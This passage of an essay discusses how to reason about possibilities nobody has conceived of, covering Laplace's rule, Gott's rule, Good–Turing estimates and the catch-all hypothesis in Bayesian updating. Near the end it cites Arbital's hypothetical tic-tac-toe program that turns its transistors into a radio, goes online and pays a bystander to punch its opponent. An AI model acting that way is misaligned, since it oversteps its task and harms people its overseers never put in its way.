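3. For this purpose, humans are one more case of the same kind.
4. So something like Laplace's rule applies, and humans very probably lack some of the abilities too.

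With a billion species and no successes, the chance that humans have everything they need is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits the argument is crude.

The problem is mostly with step 3. We are asking about humans because we are human, not because we picked a species at random, and only a species that can wonder about the limits of its understanding could ask. If the reference class is species that can wonder about this, we know of no others, so n is 0 and Laplace's rule gives 1/2, which is just the prior.

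We can also test the method on a question whose answer we know. No other species on Earth has developed physics, so by the same reasoning the chance that humans have is about one in a billion, yet they have. Wolpert could correctly reply that doing some physics is much easier than understanding everything, so humans could be exceptional in doing physics without being able to understand everything. But given that humans do physics, the comparable cases are other species that do physics, and there are none to count.

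A billion species also shouldn't count as a billion separate trials, because most of them had no brain and closely related species inherit similar brains. The broadest divisions of the animal kingdom are called phyla, and there are about 35. If we instead count each phylum as one trial, the 34 other than ours are failures, and the chance that humans have all the abilities rises from one in a billion to one in 36.

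The way Wolpert establishes step 1 is also a problem. He counts other species as falling short because they can't grasp things that humans can. Whichever species has the most advanced science will find that all the others fail this test, and it cannot fail the test itself. We would have the same record whether humans understood everything or only a small part of it. So the record is evidence about humans only if we already assume, as Laplace's rule does, that humans and other species share a single unknown chance of success.

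Wolpert also notes that human abilities now grow through a feedback loop between culture and technology, while those of other species have grown almost entirely through genetic evolution. He suspects that this loop has expanded the abilities humans already had without adding wholly new ones. If he is right, humans may well be limited, but the reason has to do with human brains, not the number of species that failed before us.

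Wolpert's biological argument seems stronger without the count. Like McGinn, he starts from the resources that brains consume, and he would expect evolution to have given humans only as much intelligence as they needed to survive on the savanna. But humans can do particle physics, which nobody needed there. Wolpert recognizes this, and the first major question of his essay is why humans have abilities so far beyond those needs.

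### Trends and hierarchies

Wolpert argues from trends that abilities will keep growing as they have over evolutionary time. This argument doesn't require humans to be a typical species. He applies it both to the intelligence of the cleverest species and to the range of abilities across all species. The mechanism he suggests is that independent organisms have repeatedly merged into larger units, as single cells did in the first animals, which could process information in ways their parts could not.

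Some of this growth is automatic. The world record for the high jump can only go up, even if athletes aren't getting any better. Suppose species were random draws from an unchanging pool. After n species, the chance that the next one would break the record for intelligence would be only 1/(n + 1). But after another n species, the chance that at least one of them had broken it would be 1/2. So even without any underlying improvement, we should expect the record to be broken eventually if life lasts long enough, though we can't infer by how much.

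The new ability could also be one we can already conceive of. If birds evolved a sense for radio waves, they would have an ability that no living species is known to have, but we could easily describe it.

Wolpert's argument from hierarchies doesn't rely on counting. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems) that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Adding that statement as an axiom makes a stronger system, but that system leaves another true statement unproved, and so on without end. Computers have a similar hierarchy. Suppose a computer had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly tells whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, which Turing proved no program can always do correctly. The computer could then solve problems that no ordinary computer can, but it would need a stronger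 oracle to always tell whether programs that use the first one will stop. Wolpert concludes that wherever human minds stand in such a hierarchy, even with every aid they could build, there are always higher levels.

This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on the choice of reference class. It shows that no single formal system or computer can settle every mathematical question, but not that anything in the universe occupies a higher level than we do. Nobody knows how to build an oracle, and building one may be physically impossible. The higher levels are also not beyond human conception, since Wolpert describes them in ordinary English. He grants this and says he is more interested in limits we could never describe.

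Wolpert approaches the question through the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and so is every sentence of human language. Wolpert thinks it would be suspiciously lucky if the deepest structure of reality fitted a medium that people developed largely for everyday conversation. An ant that thought in pheromone trails might be just as pleased with a theory of pheromone trails that covered everything it could detect. However, our use of finite strings is barely evidence either way about whether reality goes beyond what they can express, because creatures who can write only finite strings would write their mathematics in them in either case. The argument is still a good warning against complacency.

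### What one observation supports

Sometimes we have only one case to learn from. Suppose a net brings up a single fish of an unknown species, 30 cm long. How long will the next one be?

If two fish are random draws from the same population, then before we measure either of them, each is equally likely to be the longer one. So if the first turns out to be 30 cm long, it is natural to give the second a 50 per cent chance of being longer. To get a full distribution, we can spread the lower half of our credence evenly between 0 and 30 cm, and make the chance of exceeding any length above 30 cm inversely proportional to that length. The second fish then has a 25 per cent chance of being under 15 cm, a 25 per cent chance of being over 60 cm, and a 90 per cent chance of being between 3 cm and 3 m. The distribution has a median of 30 cm and an infinite mean.

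The median deserves more trust than the mean. It comes from the symmetry between the two fish, while the mean is infinite only because of the shape of the upper tail, which we chose for convenience and can't check with one fish. If, above 30 cm, the chance of exceeding a given length fell in inverse proportion to the square of that length, the median would still be 30 cm, but the mean would be 37.5 cm.

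Even the median is a reliable estimate only if we know nothing else about size. If the first fish were 10 metres long, we would expect the second to be shorter, because we know that 10 metres is unusual for a fish. Either fish is equally likely to be the longer one before we learn the first length, but this stays true afterwards only if we can't tell from that length whether the first fish is a large or small specimen.

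### Gott's rule

Gott applied similar reasoning to time. Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect* that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

The rule assumes that the moment of observation is a random point in the thing's lifetime. There is a 50 per cent chance that this point falls in the first half, which would make the future longer than the past. More generally, the chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). That chance is 3/4 when Y is a third and 1/4 when Y is 3, so there was a 50 per cent chance that the Wall's future would be between a third and three times as long as its past. For 95 per cent confidence, the limits are 1/39 and 39 times the past. Gott (1993) used these limits in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our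 future prospects* to estimate that our species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total, assuming only that "you are a random intelligent observer".

By this rule the median total lifetime is twice the present age and the mean is infinite, as in any Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.

Ord shows that Laplace's rule has much the same consequence. After n trials without a success, the chance of at least m more failures in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The median wait is about n more trials, but the mean wait is infinite, because n failures can't rule out values of p extremely close to zero. If we knew that p was above some minimum, however small, the mean would be finite. Ord warns that an infinite mean depends on extremely long durations, which some new phenomenon could cut off. He considers the median, and even the 90th percentile, less sensitive to this problem.

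The rule seems to have a good record. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. Assuming that none of them serves past the age of 100, 94.55 per cent had times in power within his 95 per cent limits, with one case still undecided.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains why this is less impressive than it sounds. About half the members of any large group chosen without regard to age are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a member whose age we know has a 50 per cent chance of living to twice that age. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, accepting all six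 bets would have brought an expected profit of $3,000. Gott declined, saying the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the sample. All six dogs died before doubling their 1999 ages, so Caves would have won every bet.

Caves shows that the rule gives valid predictions for something of known age only under a particular prior, one with no built-in time scale. He recommends the rule when we can't identify any time scale, which excludes dogs because they have an obvious one. Minds that nobody has observed meet his condition, but they may still have a time scale that we don't know. For example, the chance that such a mind exists by a certain date may depend heavily on how long its parts take to evolve.

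### Human minds as a random draw

If human minds were a random draw from all possible minds, ranked by ability, our rank would be equally likely to fall anywhere. From this single observation, we could infer a 97.5 per cent chance that at least 2.5 per cent of possible minds outrank ours, and an even chance that most of them do.

But no process draws minds from all the possible ones. Many possible minds never exist, so nobody could have turned out to have one. As with the strings of binary digits, the answer also depends on how much weight each possible mind gets, so "2.5 per cent of possible minds" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the weights.

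Gott uses a narrower reference class. He treats each of us as a random draw from intelligent observers, and counts a species as intelligent if it is self-conscious and able to reason. This avoids comparing us with bacteria, but a random observer is more likely to come from a species with a large population. Suppose there are 99 intelligent species with a million members each and one with ten billion. About 99 per cent of all observers belong to the largest species. Gott accepts this effect and infers that humans probably have a larger population than the median intelligent species. If cleverer species also tend to have larger populations, humans would probably be cleverer than the median too, and the even odds on our rank would be wrong.

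Whatever the answer, we can learn little about R from a typical mind, because R concerns the quickest possible mind, which nobody considers a random draw.

### The chance that the next one is new

Laplace's rule needs a definition of success, which is awkward when the question is whether something not on any list will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 moths at random and finds 30 species exactly once. The chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet in the collection is about 30/1,000, or 3 per cent. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

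To see why the estimate works, suppose we take each of the 1,000 moths out of the collection in turn and check whether the other 999 include its species. For 30 of the moths, they don't. A moth compared with 999 others was therefore new 3 per cent of the time. The next moth is in almost the same position, so its chance of being new is about 3 per cent.

The ecologist can make this estimate without a prior or a list of the species she hasn't seen, but it gives only their total probability, not their number. The 3 per cent could consist of 30 species that each make up 0.1 per cent of the moths, or of 30,000 species that each make up 0.0001 per cent. Either would be consistent with 30 species seen once.

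She also can't use the estimate to predict how different the next new species will be. It might differ from a known moth by one spot on the wing, or it might be unlike any insect on record. The calculation uses only whether two specimens are of the same kind, so the estimate would still be 3 per cent however strange the 30 specimens were. So someone who correctly concludes that an unknown ability will probably turn up still doesn't know what it could achieve.

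The estimate assumes that the next moth comes from the same pool as the others, so a thousand moths from a garden in Kent can't be used to predict what a trap in Borneo will catch. People don't discover abilities at random. They tend to find the conspicuous ones first, and a new instrument can give them a different pool to sample from. The sample of minds is also far too small. If we count humans as our one observation of a mind that does science, there is one kind, seen once, and the estimated chance that the next such mind will be of a new kind is 1/1, or 100 per cent. The formula gives that result after any first observation.

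### Extrapolating from past discoveries

A record of people's past failures to think of things can also serve as evidence. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has used one to cast doubt on current scientific theories, and Michael Dickens uses one to argue that the greatest existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

Dickens starts from estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice* of the chance that each danger will cause such a catastrophe within the next 100 years. They include:

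- a stellar explosion, 1 in 1,000,000,000
- an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000,000
- a supervolcano, 1 in 10,000
- nuclear war, 1 in 1,000
- an engineered pandemic, 1 in 30
- AI that doesn't share human aims, 1 in 10.

Natural dangers have the lowest figures, and those that depend on recent or future technology have the highest. Ord points out that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the dangers he discusses, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. Dickens extrapolates that if technology keeps creating new dangers, and the newer ones tend to be worse, those not yet discovered may be worse still.

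The history makes it likely that the list will get longer, but it is much weaker evidence about how bad the additions will be. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so Ord's figures are judgements rather than observed frequencies, and Dickens is extending a trend in Ord's judgements. People may also overestimate dangers that they barely understand. Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries without an asteroid wiping it out, which is good evidence that such impacts are rare, but there is no comparable record for engineered viruses. If every danger looks alarming until people have studied it for a while, the newest will always look worst, even if all are equally unlikely.

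Dickens raises this objection himself but isn't persuaded, because he thinks modern technology makes most of human history a poor reference class for the present. He may be right, but excluding that history leaves very few centuries from which to extrapolate. He puts his confidence in the overall argument at no more than 50 per cent.

It isn't always clear what counts as a new danger. Scientists first proposed in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could cause a nuclear winter, decades after people began to fear that nuclear war might end humanity. Nuclear winter could count as a newly discovered risk or as a detail of a known one, and the estimated rate of past discoveries depends on that choice.

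Few people have tried to estimate the probability of unknown risks. Ord gives unforeseen dangers created by humans a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. In a 2015 report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" 1 in 1,000. Ord's figure is more than 30 times theirs, and it is hard to see how the record of past discoveries could show that either is wrong.

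## Reserving probability for what nobody has thought of

Ord's 1 in 30 and Pamlin and Armstrong's 1 in 1,000 are both credences in "something else". Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis, which says that the truth is something other than every hypothesis stated so far. People who divide all their credence among the possibilities they can list give the catch-all zero, usually without noticing, as did the gambler who had never heard of American roulette wheels. Giving it some credence would have allowed for the possibility that she was wrong, but she would have had to decide how much to give it, and what to do with that credence once the ball started landing in a pocket marked 00.

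### Why updating needs a catch-all

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) uses the example of a food inspector to show what goes wrong when a list of hypotheses is incomplete. The inspector visits a restaurant in secret and tests five dishes for salmonella, using strips she believes are perfectly reliable. She thinks each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. All five dishes test positive.

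The probability of five positives is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If the inspector starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, she ends up thinking the kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely to be careless as careful. But she has not considered that the strips may be contaminated and turn positive whatever they touch, which would explain the results much better.

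Her mistake is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, P(E), which is the overall probability of the evidence. To calculate it, she has to add up every way in which the evidence could have come about. If C is the catch-all,

P(E) = P(careful) × P(E given careful) + P(careless) × P(E given careless) + P(C) × P(E given C).

Leaving out the last term makes the total too small and her final credences too large. Like the gambler, she gets no warning of the error, because her credences still add up to 1.

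She could avoid the denominator by asking only how much likelier one hypothesis is than another. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, explains why that isn't enough in a criminal trial. A juror may correctly judge that the prosecution's story is a hundred times likelier than the defence's, but that ratio determines the probability of guilt only if one of the two stories must be true.

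### A hypothesis that makes no predictions

Suppose the inspector gives the careful and careless kitchens 0.45 each and reserves 0.1 for something else. To update, she needs x, the probability of five positives if the truth is something else. Her conclusion depends almost entirely on x, but she can't work it out from a hypothesis described only as "something else".

| Value of x | Credence in a careless kitchen | Credence in something else |
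|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | 0 |
| 0.00032 (the same as for a careless kitchen) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1/32 (as if each result were a coin toss) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The catch-all includes both contaminated strips, which would make x equal to 1, and a faulty batch that never turns positive, which would make it 0. The right value of x is an average over everything in the catch-all, weighted by credences the inspector doesn't have.

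Looking for the best explanation instead of calculating probabilities doesn't help. Jellema discusses an example in which you come home to find the lock broken, the furniture overturned and your valuables gone. A burglary would explain all this, while "something other than a burglary" explains none of it. As an explanation, it is therefore worse than any story at all, even one about aliens who broke the lock while dancing wildly to ska.

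### Kyle Stanford's argument from history

Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the catch-all should get a high probability for theories about the most fundamental parts of nature. Scientists often reach such theories by listing the plausible candidates, ruling out all but one, and accepting the one that remains. Stanford studied cases, some from nineteenth-century work on heredity, in which scientists did this confidently and later scientists preferred a theory that the earlier ones had never considered. He inferred that today's fundamental theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of and that fit current evidence at least as well. He thought we should use these theories to predict what we can observe, but not believe that they are true.

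The philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, works out what this would mean for a Bayesian. Suppose the best theory has a credence of 0.3 and four known rivals have 0.1 each. The catch-all gets the remaining 0.3, on the grounds that at least one unconceived theory is probably as plausible as the best known one. Experiments then refute all four rivals. The best theory and the catch-all share the freed credence in proportion, so each ends at 0.5. In general, elimination can raise a theory H no higher than

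P(H) / (P(H) + P(C)),

which is 1/2 when the two start out equal. The theory has beaten every competitor anyone can name, and it is still no better than an even bet.

The cap applies only while no evidence counts against the catch-all. If the best theory guaranteed a surprising result that would have a probability of only 0.1 if the theory were false, observing that result would raise the theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.91. But this 0.1 is the inspector's x again, and it is hard to defend because an unconceived rival as good as the best theory might have predicted the same result.

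Ruhmkorff disputes Stanford's premise. He thinks the history shows at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when there are some, not that there are any now. An editor who often misses spelling mistakes has reason to distrust her checking, but not much reason to think that a particular page contains a mistake. A defender of Stanford could answer that there was an alternative in each of Stanford's cases. That is true, but Stanford could list only cases in which an alternative eventually turned up.

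Better evidence may come too late for anyone now alive. If scientists searched hard for alternatives for centuries and still held the same theories, that would be a good reason to give the catch-all less probability. Ruhmkorff compares today's scientists to masons who start a cathedral knowing that they won't see it finished. He tentatively concludes that in the meantime they may choose to be optimistic or pessimistic about their theories, partly because some of them will do better work if they believe the theories they are working on. This may be sensible advice for running a laboratory, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely the theories are to be true.

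### When a new idea arrives

Suppose it now occurs to the inspector that the strips may be contaminated. She has no new evidence and no earlier credence in contamination for Bayes' rule to update. The simplest remedy, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off", is to give the new hypothesis some of the catch-all's credence. The inspector goes back to her starting credences, moves 0.01 from "something else" to contamination, and applies the old test results again.

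| Hypothesis | Old prior | New prior | Probability of five positives | Final credence, leaving out the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen, good strips | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000000004 |
| Careless kitchen, good strips | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00032 | 0.014 |
| Contaminated strips | None | 0.01 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Something else | 0.10 | 0.09 | Unknown | Left out |

Before the tests, contamination was 45 times less likely than a careless kitchen with good strips. Now it is 69 times more likely. (If all three named hypotheses start out equal, as Wenmackers and Romeijn assume, it is 3,125 times more likely.)

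Earman worried that the catch-all would have little probability left for later hypotheses. If each new hypothesis gets half of what is left of the original 0.1, the tenth starts with about 0.0001, however good it is, only because nine others came first.

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem in their "open-minded Bayesianism" by leaving the catch-all's prior as an unspecified quantity, τ, between 0 and 1. Most of the time the inspector ignores τ and works with credences that assume the truth is on her list. When she thinks of a new hypothesis, she gives it part of τ, which can't run out because it has no specified value. She decides what the new hypothesis's prior should have been relative to those of the others, reweighs the old evidence, and goes back to ignoring τ.

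The drawback is that she only learns how the hypotheses on her list compare with one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, which may be reasonable for a working scientist. It is a serious drawback for someone asking whether there are kinds of mind that nobody has thought of, because that question is about the catch-all itself.

### Whether old ratios should survive

Shaving off doesn't change the inspector's other starting credences. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more general rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between their credences in the old ones should stay the same. The rule also works without a catch-all. If the inspector had started with 0.5 for each kind of kitchen, she could give contamination 0.01 and reduce the other two to 0.495 each. But the rule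 doesn't determine how much credence she should give contamination.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that reasonable people often break this rule. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise party, and you now think it more likely than before, relative to an affair, that they are just warm friends. Steele and Stefánsson also point out that learning about special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving.

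Their third example involves no surprising event. You are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. Then you realize that the language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so the language is probably easy. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

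The same thing can happen to the inspector. Each hypothesis in her table combines a claim about the kitchen with a claim about the strips, but she only wants to know whether the kitchen is careful. If contamination is equally likely in either kind of kitchen, her credence is now 0.49 that the kitchen is careful and 0.51 that it is careless. Before she thought of contamination, the ratio was 3.2 million to one.

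One way to defend the rule is to apply it only to her credences from before the tests. The two kinds of kitchen were equally likely then, and they still are if she adds the possibility of contamination at that stage. The ratio changes only when she weighs the test results again. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar defence, in which awareness grows first and a separate act of learning follows, but reject it because they see nothing to prompt the second step. Their objection seems too hasty for the inspector and the surprise party, where a particular piece of old evidence plainly needs to be reconsidered. It is stronger in the case of the film, where the old evidence is everything you know about the owner and about thrillers, and you may never have had credences that didn't already take it into account.

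Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, offers a weaker rule, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can change only if the evidence rules out part of one of them. Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, which he had never heard of, and that his tests rule one of them out. If he splits C's probability evenly between the variants and then updates, the probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but C, which was as likely as B, is now half as likely. When the evidence rules out part of every old possibility, the rule allows almost any change.

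Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, asks why anyone should keep the old ratios after learning that the list behind them was incomplete. His example carries over to the inspector. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the right prior for a careful kitchen is 1/2 and 10 per cent confident that it is 2/3, and she always uses the prior she trusts most. When she thinks of contamination, the first prior splits into ten versions, each with a different probability of contamination and each getting 9 per cent of her confidence. The second has only one version, which keeps its 10 per cent. So she switches from 1/2 to 2/3, though she has learned nothing about kitchens.

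Schipper thinks a procedure like this may suit ideas that transform how a person sees a question. But the switch happens only because the inspector picks a single prior. If she averaged her priors instead, her starting credence in a careful kitchen would be about 0.52 both before and after the new idea.

### De Canson's defence of the catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to assign it a credence. "Something else" seems to mean everything possible except what is on the list, and it isn't clear that someone who can't describe the missing possibilities understands "everything possible".

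De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that catch-alls are ordinary. Anyone who thinks it might rain also thinks it might not, and "not rain" covers everything else the weather could do. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems already has some credence that it is neither, even if they have never heard of short stories. When they do hear of short stories, "neither" splits into "short stories" and "something else still". "Poems" would split in the same way if they learned that some poems are in prose. On this view, a new idea always divides a possibility that was already there, so ordinary probability theory needs no special rule for adding possibilities.

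De Canson also denies that credences in a catch-all must be arbitrary, because a person can have evidence about how likely it is without knowing what it contains. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many earlier theories failed can be confident that the true theory is not among those proposed so far.

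This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could ever have grounds for deciding how much probability to give a catch-all. It helps the inspector less, since she would still have to guess how probable five positives are if the catch-all is true. In de Canson's examples, the grounds come from knowing the person who chose the book or from a long record of discarded theories. But nobody chose which minds are possible, and people can infer little about minds from past discoveries unless those minds resemble what has already been discovered.

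### How large it should be

People tend to make the catch-all too small. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to imagine 100 occasions on which a car fails to start and to say how many were due to each cause in a diagram. The full diagram had six kinds of cause (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine faults and vandalism) and a branch for "all other problems". Other participants saw a diagram with three of the six missing. They should have counted the occasions due to the missing causes under "all other problems", but mostly they didn't.

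| Causes left out | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 0.227 | 0.611 |

The right-hand column adds up what people who saw the full diagram gave to the missing causes and to "all other problems". Those who saw the shorter diagrams reserved only about a third of that. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. (Some of the effect may come from people's habit of splitting probability evenly over whatever list they see.)

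The experiment can't show how much probability to reserve for causes that nobody has ever thought of, because the missing causes were things like flat batteries, which the participants knew about but had overlooked. It therefore doesn't justify tripling one's own catch-all as a correction. Tripling also can't be a general rule, since a person who had already reserved 0.4 would end up with an impossible probability of 1.2.

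In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Fischhoff looked for the same weakness in physicists by comparing the error bars on old measurements with the values accepted later. If the error bars on 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958 had been right, the accepted value would have fallen outside the 98 per cent range about 2 per cent of the time, but it did so 11 per cent of the time. The 50 per cent range contained it only 41 per cent of the time. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his margin.

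A natural explanation is that physicists can allow only for the sources of error they know about. If so, the excess of 9 percentage points roughly measures what they missed, or how badly they misjudged the errors they knew about. It is one of the few such measurements available, but it comes from a field in which people measured the same quantity repeatedly and eventually learned the answer. The Good–Turing estimate has a similar limitation.

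Jellema thinks there may be no reasonable figure for the catch-all in a criminal case. If it is too low, a good new explanation won't get the credence it deserves, and if it is too high, the prosecution can't prove anything. (Anthony DiGiovanni's work on unawareness gives other reasons to doubt that a single number is justified.) Instead of assigning a number, Jellema recommends that courts look for specific signs that an explanation is missing. For example, the police may have investigated only one suspect, or every story told in court may contain impossible jumps in time. Without such signs, a court may treat its list of explanations as complete.

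The inspector had a sign of this sort, because even her best hypothesis gave five positives a chance of only 1 in 3,125. A low probability isn't enough by itself, since any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, and nobody suspects the coin because of it. Five positives out of five are suspicious because we can easily imagine some simple fault producing them. It is less clear what would make anyone suspect a possibility they could not imagine even roughly.

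### When a search finds nothing

Physicists were confident about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, long before the Large Hadron Collider detected the Higgs particle in 2012. They were confident partly because decades of work had produced no other satisfactory way to account for the data. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that failing to find an alternative can be a legitimate reason to believe a theory, even though it doesn't test any of the theory's predictions. They reason that a failed search is evidence that few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the more likely it is that scientists already have the right theory.

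Suppose a theory has either one unconceived alternative or nine, and we think these equally likely. If all the theories, including the known one, have the same chance of being right, that chance is 1/2 in the first case and 1/10 in the second, so our credence in the known theory is 0.3. Scientists then search for alternatives, with a 30 per cent chance of finding any given one, and find none. The probability of finding none is 0.7 if there is one alternative and 0.7⁹, or about 0.04, if there are nine. Our credence in the known theory therefore rises to 0.48.

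But the search may have failed only because the problem is very hard. Suppose we initially thought there was an even chance that the search had only a 1 per cent chance of finding each alternative. Our credence in the theory then rises only from 0.3 to 0.36, while our credence that the problem is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.72. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A failed search may be stronger evidence that the problem is beyond current science than that the theory is right.

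The argument doesn't work for possibilities that humans could never conceive of. A human search would find none of them however many there were, so finding none is not evidence about how many exist. If centuries of philosophy and science fiction had produced no new idea of what a mind could be, that would be some evidence against kinds of mind that people could think of but haven't, but it wouldn't change the probability of kinds they could never think of.

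Dawid and colleagues also prove that someone can be certain that the number of alternatives is finite, and 99 per cent sure that it is at most five, yet still have an infinite expected number. This happens if the remaining 1 per cent of their credence has a heavy enough tail. The expected number is then no use for estimating how many alternatives are missing from the list.

### A probability without a value

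Even if we could settle on a credence of 0.05 in the catch-all, we would not know how to act on it. Consider a project worth $10 million if its outcome is one we have thought of. Its expected value is $9.5 million plus 0.05 times the value of the unknown outcome. The project is worth doing unless the unknown outcome is worse, on average, than a loss of $190 million, and knowing that its probability is 0.05 doesn't help us judge whether it is.

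*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models a person as having both a probability of meeting a consequence they can't now describe and a separate utility for doing so. A high utility represents excitement about the unknown, and a low one represents fear. This may describe how people choose, but it doesn't establish whether fear or excitement is the right response, and two people who agree on the probability can reasonably do opposite things.

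The gap is just as wide for R, the speed of the fastest possible mind relative to the best human. Such a mind might be faster because of faster parts, many workers in parallel, better methods or something else. Suppose we give each of the three named sources a credence of 0.3 and an average R of 100, and reserve 0.1 for a catch-all. The named sources then contribute 90 to the mean of R. The catch-all contributes a tenth of its own average R, which we know only to be between 1 and 1,000,000, so the mean is somewhere between 90.1 and 100,090. If we cut the catch-all to 0.01 and share the rest equally among the named sources, the mean can still be anywhere from 99 to about 10,100. Without the upper bound on R, the mean could be arbitrarily large, however small a credence we gave the catch-all.

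## Reasons to expect capabilities nobody has imagined

Anyone who assigns some probability to abilities nobody has thought of should have a reason to think they exist. The usual reason is that people in the past were badly wrong about what was possible, so we probably are too. Machines that already outperform humans at particular tasks provide some newer evidence. Both are fairly good grounds for thinking we have missed something, but much weaker grounds for thinking that what we have missed is vast.

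### Options people miss and options they wouldn't recognise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, calls an agent (anything that chooses actions to reach a goal) "cognitively uncontainable" when people can't hold all its options in their minds. The classic example in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, is the chess computer Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict a stronger one move by move, but can predict who will win.

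An agent can surprise us even if it is less competent than a human overall, because it may be searching among options that people find hard to search.

Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its solution even if we saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold. Nobody in the 11th century knew enough about pressure and temperature to see why this would work.

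People in the 11th century would have noticed the cold air from a running air conditioner, and a patient teacher could have explained the physics to them, since their brains were like ours. The air conditioner was unconceived at the time, but not inconceivable. No explanation would help a chimpanzee in an air-conditioned room understand the machine. The 11th-century example gives no reason to think we are in the chimpanzee's position.

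People in 1050 could also have described the effect, a room that stays cool on the hottest day of the year. But if they had estimated its probability by adding up the chances that each method they knew would work, their estimate would have been much too low.

### When a domain is rich enough

Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and people have worked through all of them.

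*Rich domain*, a related encyclopedia entry, gives two conditions for a domain to be rich relative to our intelligence. Its options must be too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to find all the best strategies, and our knowledge of it must not let us easily rule out particular outcomes. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that more computing power must lead to better solutions than the current best. A twelve-digit combination lock fails this test, although it has a trillion combinations. A wrong combination gives no hint of the right one, so even a genius would have to try them one by one, and trying them all at one per second would take almost 32,000 years.

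Chess has far too many positions for anyone to examine, but we know all its rules. We can be certain, for example, that a bishop will never reach a square of the other colour. A chess program can beat us with moves we missed, but we can still confirm the checkmate. To be strongly uncontainable, an agent would have to use rules we don't know.

Real games have more options than their rules suggest. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. A burglar can ignore a lock's combination and drill through it. On this view, nearly every real problem may be rich in unexpected options. But some still have firm limits. For example, no chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei.

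### The historical observer

Arbital asks what would have happened if people in the 10th century had tried to set an upper limit on the technology of the 20th. Presumably they would have set it far too low. The argument from this to our own position goes roughly as follows:

1. People in the past who tried to say what would ever be possible missed most of what later proved possible.
2. They missed it because they knew too little about the world, not because they had worse brains.
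3. Our knowledge of the world is also incomplete.
4. So we are probably missing a lot of what is possible too.

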